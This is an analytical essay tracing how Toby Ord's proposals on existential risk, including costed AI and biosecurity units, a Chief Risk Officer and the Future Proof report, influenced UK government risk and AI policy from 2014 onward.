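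In the September brief, they and their co-authors had estimated the expected annual loss from a technological catastrophe. World output was $70 trillion a year, and at a discount rate of 3 percent all future output was worth more than $2,000 trillion. They took a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe over the century from a poll of participants at a 2008 Oxford conference, and spread it evenly, at 0.1 percent a year. If a catastrophe destroyed a tenth of the total value, the expected loss would be 2,000 trillion × 0.001 × 0.1, or $200 billion a year. Removing the risk completely would be worth roughly that much to the whole world, but the figure does not show what any particular programme would achieve.

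The chapter describes four political difficulties that explain why governments might do too little even if they accept all this. One is the public-good problem that Ord later described for the UN, which is worse when a single uncooperative country could cause severe problems. Another is that the countermeasures are speculative, so they are hard to agree on. The burdens of regulation also fall on regulators and particular industries, who will notice them, while the benefits are spread thinly and mostly invisible. Finally, many of the people who would benefit have not been born, so they cannot vote.

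After this list, Beckstead and Ord made a modest request. They asked the government to investigate AI further and to include its long-term risks in horizon scanning, the organised search for future risks and opportunities. More broadly, they wanted foresight programmes, risk assessments and policy research to consider existential risks. These steps would not by themselves make anyone safer, but one country can take them alone, at little expense and without regulating anybody, so the request avoids most of the political difficulties they had just described.

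The September brief had gone further. Its proposals included adding these risks to official risk registers, commissioning an independent review modelled on the Stern Review of the economics of climate change, setting up a government contact point where scientists could report safety concerns anonymously, and requiring institutes doing dangerous research to insure against catastrophe. Beckstead and Ord may have left these proposals out because Walport wanted evidence for his own recommendations.

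### How the government used it

Walport wrote the main report with Claire Craig, the director of his office. In *Innovation*, Walport and Craig (2014) cited Beckstead and Ord in one paragraph. It starts with a warning about the "Pandora's box" argument that a new technology may have unforeseen consequences and threaten the human race. Walport and Craig credited Beckstead and Ord's chapter with describing the challenges of "the very narrow class of risk" that is conceivable but has little evidence behind it. They agreed that for such cases "we must constantly scan the horizon". They then observed that humans had opened Pandora's box when they discovered fire and learned to work metal.

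The chapter had a small but traceable effect. The government's most senior scientist cited it and accepted its main recommendation in general terms. But Walport and Craig never mentioned AI, and none of their calls for action concerns existential risk. They wanted infrastructure planning to make better use of the National Risk Register, decisions about innovation to draw on independent evidence, and regulators to be accountable for what they forbid as well as what they allow. The comparison with fire also leaves out the chapter's main point, that before nuclear weapons no technology could have destroyed most of the world's population.

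The two texts also differed on method. Walport and Craig thought it was a mistake to debate a technology in general, and wanted each discussion to start from specific uses. That works well for a nanoparticle in a household product but is harder to apply to a machine that could do most human jobs, where the worry comes from the breadth of its abilities. Geoengineering suited their approach better, and they used it as an example of a technology that needs international decisions. A case study in Beckstead and Ord's chapter also covers geoengineering, but two Cambridge researchers wrote it, and Walport and Craig did not cite it on this point.

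In its annual report for 2014–15, the Government Office for Science claimed that Walport's report had helped to reframe the debate on risk, strongly influenced the office's own work and led the UK's research councils to plan joint work on risk. The web page for Walport's report had 7,917 views, the most for any of the office's publications outside its Foresight projects. The office did not mention existential risk in its account of the report's influence. It was also running a horizon-scanning programme with the Cabinet Office, and one example it gave of this work was helping officials think about "opportunities from emerging technologies and the future of regulation". It did not mention long-term risks from AI there either, although the annual report covers only the first few months after the chapter came out.

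## Proposals for managing extreme risks in the UK, from 2020, and what followed

On January 27, 2021, Ord sent written evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning. The Lords had set up the committee in October 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, to examine how the UK prepares for national disasters. As a parliamentary committee, it could question ministers and publish recommendations, but ministers did not have to follow them. Ord volunteered his advice in response to a public call for evidence, which drew 99 submissions. He wrote as if for ministers, including salaries and office costs for every post he wanted them to create.

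### The odds of catastrophe

Ord, in *Three lines of defence*, repeated his estimates from *The Precipice* of the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years:

| Cause | Chance |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human ones) | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 each |
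| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars | 1 in 10,000 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

If the causes are independent, removing AI from the list would roughly halve the total. Ord warned the committee that these were "rough personal estimates" and that other experts would differ. He had written in the book that each could easily be three times too high or too low, which would put the risk from AI between 1 in 30 and 3 in 10.

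In *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), the House of Lords committee later criticised the government's likelihood figures, for reasons that apply to such figures in general. The National Security Risk Assessment, the government's internal ranking of the main risks to the country, scored each risk by its chance of happening in the next two years. The committee objected that nobody can accurately quantify the likelihood of many risks, and that plotting the scores on a chart may create false confidence. Where statistics are lacking, an estimate can be uncertain by a factor of ten or more. This applies even more to Ord's figure for AI, since there has been no AI catastrophe from which to calculate a rate.

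An annex to Ord's evidence, by the Cambridge researchers Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon, offers a partial reply. They complained that the official assessment left out improbable and emerging risks and paid too little attention to those whose likelihood is hard to estimate. Leaving a risk out amounts to treating it as negligible, and the government had already badly underestimated one risk. Its public risk register had expected new infectious diseases other than influenza to kill up to 100 people. This is a good reason to include AI in the assessment, but it does not make the estimate of 1 in 10 reliable enough to use in allocating a budget.

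### Three lines of defence

Ord's main proposal was that the UK government manage extreme risks with three lines of defence, a model he borrowed from industry. In a company that uses it, the managers responsible for a risk deal with it day to day, a separate office oversees them, and independent auditors check the whole arrangement. He thought that, for extreme risks, the government had a weak first line and lacked the second and third.

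The first line would be eight small units inside government departments, covering AI, biological security, extreme climate change, defence and cybersecurity, the electrical grid, research, the government's own risk management, and international work. Ord wanted each unit to be a real part of its department rather than an extension of the centre of government.

A new Deputy National Security Adviser for extreme risks, with an Office for Risk Management, would form the second line. The adviser would be the single point of accountability and would take over the National Security Risk Assessment. Ord wanted someone very senior, with vocal political support, who cared more about extreme risks than about short-term emergencies or promotion. The scheme depends on finding someone who meets these demanding requirements.

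The third line would be a National Extreme Risks Institute, legally independent of government and able to raise its own money. It would audit the government's work and send recommendations to the new adviser.

| Part | Staff | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Eight departmental units | 24 | £2.08 million |
| Deputy National Security Adviser and office | 11 | £999,000 |
| Independent institute | 13 | £1.02 million |
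| First projects | – | £4.14 million |

Ord gave the running cost of the three lines as £4.12 million, slightly more than the parts add up to, and the full cost as £8.26 million. The financial case does not depend on the 1 in 6 estimate. Ord and colleagues later put the cost of Covid-19 to the UK at over £300 billion in 2020 alone. At that cost, the scheme would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of such a disaster by about 0.003 percentage points. The calculation shows how little the scheme would have to achieve, but gives no evidence that 48 officials and experts would achieve it.

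Ord also told the committee that philanthropists might contribute around £5 million, and that about 20 experts had expressed interest in leading or working in the new bodies. The donations would make the proposal cheaper for the Treasury, but Ord did not address whether an auditor that depended on donors with firm views about which risks matter most would be independent of them, even if it was independent of ministers.

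### The AI unit and its projects

The AI Risk Unit would have been in the business department, with three staff, a head and two coordinators, and would have cost about £260,000 a year. The biological security unit would have had six staff and cost £514,000. This difference looks odd given Ord's estimate that unaligned AI is three times as likely as an engineered pandemic to cause an existential catastrophe. The climate unit would have cost almost exactly as much as the AI unit, though Ord estimated the risk from climate change to be a hundred times lower than the risk from AI.

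The project budget reverses the order, with £2.19 million for AI, more than half of the total, and £318,000 for biosecurity. With the units included, AI would get about £2.45 million and biosecurity £832,000. That is close to the three-to-one ratio of Ord's estimates, but probably by coincidence, because several of the largest projects had no price yet.

Two AI projects did have one. A new body of six experts, perhaps at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, would track AI progress for £570,000 a year. It would measure the technology's spread, its effects on the economy and on catastrophic risk, and who had access to computing power. The other £1.62 million would bring technical people into government, through 16 new posts and a scheme like TechCongress, an American programme that places technologists with members of Congress. (The prices for two civil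 service grades seem to have been swapped, which changes the total by only about £45,000.)

Ord left two other AI proposals without a price. One was free computing power for researchers working on AI safety or socially useful applications, who could not afford what companies spend. The other was money for research on four problems, which the separate research unit would award from a wider fund:

- Alignment: how to train a system to pursue what people want when nobody can specify the goal exactly. A system told only to maximise the money in a bank account might commit crimes to do it.
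- Robustness: how to keep it behaving well in situations unlike its training, including ones that an attacker has designed.
- Interpretability: how to inspect its internal workings and understand why it gives the answers it does.
- Assurance: how to show that it is safe enough for uses such as defence or the power grid, where traditional testing methods usually fail.

Ord also made AI proposals for defence. He wanted the UK to promise not to build AI into the command, control and communications of nuclear weapons, because automation could raise the risk of an accidental launch. He also wanted a regulator for military software and a new definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The Ministry of Defence counted a weapon as autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent", a standard that no system in development would meet.

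These proposals went much further than the 2014 chapter, which had asked the government to investigate AI and include it in horizon scanning. They were also less Ord's own work, because researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute and at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had prepared the costed projects.

### From the evidence to *Future Proof*

In June 2021, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank on extreme risks, published *Future Proof*, which Ord wrote with Angus Mercer, the centre's chief executive, and Sophie Dannreuther, its director. *Future Proof* kept the three lines and their cost, now rounded to £8.3 million, but proposed a Chief Risk Officer in place of the Deputy National Security Adviser. The officer would be able to assign risks to ministers and hold those ministers to account. British ministers answer to Parliament and the Prime Minister,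 so an official could use that power only with very strong backing from Downing Street.

The AI proposals changed little. The free computing power would now cost about £35 million a year, over four times the cost of the three lines. In his Lords evidence, Ord had listed testing AI systems throughout their lifetime only as a possible project for the defence unit. This testing now had a budget of £200,000 a year, and specialists would try to break into the government's systems to find their flaws. The nuclear proposal now also included a UK promise not to aim cyber operations at the nuclear command systems of countries in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

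*Future Proof* describes AI risk more broadly than the Lords evidence does, distinguishing deliberate misuse, accidents, and structural harms such as mass unemployment or the concentration of power in a few companies and states. It includes the 1 in 6 estimate but omits the 1 in 10 estimate for AI. The omission was sensible in a document for officials, who could accept the case for monitoring AI without accepting a disputed number. Ord shares the credit for the AI section with Jess Whittlestone, Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung, specialists in AI policy who contributed to it.

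The proposals focused on AI and biosecurity and covered other dangers less. They no longer included a tax on carbon emissions with the revenue paid back to the public, research on asteroids and supervolcanoes, or public funding for alternatives to meat. Ord and his co-authors explained that climate change and nuclear war already got much more attention from policymakers.

### Attention from ministers

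Ord's biography in *Future Proof* lists the Cabinet Office among the bodies he had advised. The Cabinet Office coordinates the government's work and oversees the national risk assessment, so much of the Lords evidence was about its responsibilities. But neither text describes any work he did directly for it, and no other record of such work is known. The claim may refer to talks about these proposals or to something years earlier.

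The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy* notes that Penny Mordaunt, then a Cabinet Office minister, mentioned Ord's institute in connection with the government's 2021 consultation on resilience. In September 2021 Boris Johnson, then Prime Minister, compared humanity to a reckless teenager in a speech to the UN General Assembly, and credited "the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord" with the remark that we are just old enough to get ourselves into serious trouble.

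Johnson was asking other countries to cut emissions before the climate conference in Glasgow. He used a phrase from a book in which Ord estimates that the existential risk from climate change is a hundredth of the risk from AI. He did not adopt any of Ord's proposals. The quotation is evidence that Johnson or a speechwriter knew the book and liked the image.

### The committee's Chief Risk Officer

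The Lords committee's report, published in December 2021, recommended a Government Chief Risk Officer to head an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience, which would set standards, audit departments and publish its own analysis. *Future Proof* uses the same job title, and both proposals would let someone outside the departments check their plans.

The committee's design, however, differed from Ord's. It combined most of his second and third lines in a single body and left his eight units out of its recommendation. It also wanted the officials who already produced the national risk assessment to keep doing so. Its argument for independence came from Oliver Letwin, a former minister, who said that a minister for resilience would never persuade the Chancellor to spend money on things that were not happening. The same objection applies to Ord's Deputy National Security Adviser, who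 would have even less power over the budget.

In the passage leading up to the recommendation, the House of Lords committee quotes or cites Letwin and several other witnesses, but not Ord. Still, the committee probably knew his proposal well. Two of its members, Martin Rees and Des Browne, had endorsed *Future Proof*, as had Letwin, and two of the biosecurity contributors, Cassidy Nelson and Piers Millett, gave oral evidence. On the grades set out earlier, this is circumstantial evidence of influence on a parliamentary recommendation. Many companies have a chief risk officer, so the committee could have found the idea elsewhere.

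The UK Government replied in March 2022 with its *Government Response to the Report "Preparing for Extreme Risks"*. It neither accepted nor rejected the proposed officer and office. It said that such changes would "fold into a wider program of reform", and that it would consider the committee's findings alongside other reviews, including the National Audit Office's report on preparedness for Covid-19.

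### Resilience policy since 2022

The reform produced different posts. The government split its emergency staff in the Cabinet Office into a unit for responding to crises and a Resilience Directorate for preparing for them. In its resilience framework of December 2022, it promised a Head of Resilience. When the Lords debated the committee's report the following month, the minister presented the new structure as a step forward, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023). Another page of Parallel Parliament's record of the debate shows that the committee's chair, James Arbuthnot, was still asking for a Chief Risk Officer.

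The Head of Resilience has a different job from the proposed Chief Risk Officer. The UK Government describes the role as driving "collaboration and coordination", but *Future Proof* had argued that the lack of clear accountability was a bigger problem than coordination. Its publisher, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, evidently did not think the government had solved that problem, because it was still calling for the three lines, a Chief Risk Officer and an independent institute after the government updated the framework.

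In 2022 the government began to assess most non-malicious risks over five years instead of two, a change in the direction that Ord wanted. The link to his advice is weak, because many witnesses had told the committee that two years was too short, and a review of the risk assessment's method was already under way when *Future Proof* came out.

The cause of later changes is better documented. The UK Government (2025) reports that the Prime Minister created a single ministerial committee, the National Security Council (Resilience), in July 2024. The public inquiry into Covid-19 published its first report that month, and the government then announced a review of national resilience, which it calls "a direct and immediate response". The inquiry recommended an independent statutory body for emergency preparedness. By then, people with no connection to Ord supported the idea of an outside auditor.

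In 2025 the UK Government published an analysis of chronic, or slow-moving, risks and a new action plan, according to its *Module 1 Implementation Update* (2025). The UK Government (2026) reports five new Chief Resilience Officers and a coming review of the Civil Contingencies Act, the main law on emergencies. The officers work in local partnerships of emergency services and councils. Their title is similar to that of the officer proposed earlier, but they do not oversee ministers or national departments.

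### AI policy after *Future Proof*

*Future Proof* was explicitly meant to shape the government's coming AI strategy. In the National AI Strategy, published in September 2021, the government said it took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", which was also Ord's concern. This was fourteen months before ChatGPT's release, so the release, which is the usual explanation for British interest in AI risk, cannot explain the statement. However, researchers at Oxford, Cambridge and elsewhere had been making the same argument as Ord for years, and no known document connects the statement to him.

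AI entered the National Risk Register in August 2023 as a chronic risk, without a detailed scenario like those for a pandemic or a cyberattack. The entry mentioned disinformation and loss of economic competitiveness, which are far less severe than human extinction. It also appeared nine months after ChatGPT's release, when almost every government was writing about AI. Even if Ord's criticism of the register helped, nobody could separate its effect from that of the new technology.

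It is harder to tell whether Ord's proposals influenced the AI Safety Institute, which the government launched in November 2023. Like the AI unit and the monitoring body that Ord proposed, it brought technical experts into government to follow AI progress and study its dangers. But it grew out of a taskforce with £100 million of initial funding, several hundred times the yearly cost of Ord's unit, and its central task was to test companies' most advanced models. Ord's unit had no such task, although *Future Proof* suggested using public computing power to scrutinise commercial systems. Jade Leung, who had contributed to the AI section, became the institute's chief technology officer. Her appointment shows the government hired from the same small circle of experts, and she had expertise of her own to offer. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis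 on crime and national security.

The other AI proposals had mixed fortunes:

| Proposal | What followed | Evidence of a link to Ord |
|---|---|---|
| Keep AI out of nuclear command systems | In 2022 the Ministry of Defence promised human political control of nuclear weapons, whatever use it made of AI | Weak: the promise is narrower, and a US commission had already urged human control |
| Free computing power for safety research | In 2023 the government announced a national AI Research Resource | Weak: a government-commissioned review of computing had called for one |
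| New definition of lethal autonomous weapons | In 2024 the ministry declined to adopt an official definition | None |

The government commitment that most closely matches a proposal in *Future Proof* is the UK Biosecurity Leadership Council, promised in the Biological Security Strategy of June 2023. *Future Proof* had proposed a Biosecurity Leadership Council with much the same membership, drawn from government, academia and business. The shared name is better evidence of influence than a general interest in pandemics would be, but the idea could have come from elsewhere. The UK already had a Synthetic Biology Leadership Council, which *Future Proof* cites as a model, and the government had announced a review of its biosecurity strategy before *Future Proof* appeared. The idea may not have been Ord's either. His evidence to the Lords had asked only for a liaison officer, and the council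 first appeared in a section to which Nelson, Millett and their colleague Gregory Lewis contributed.
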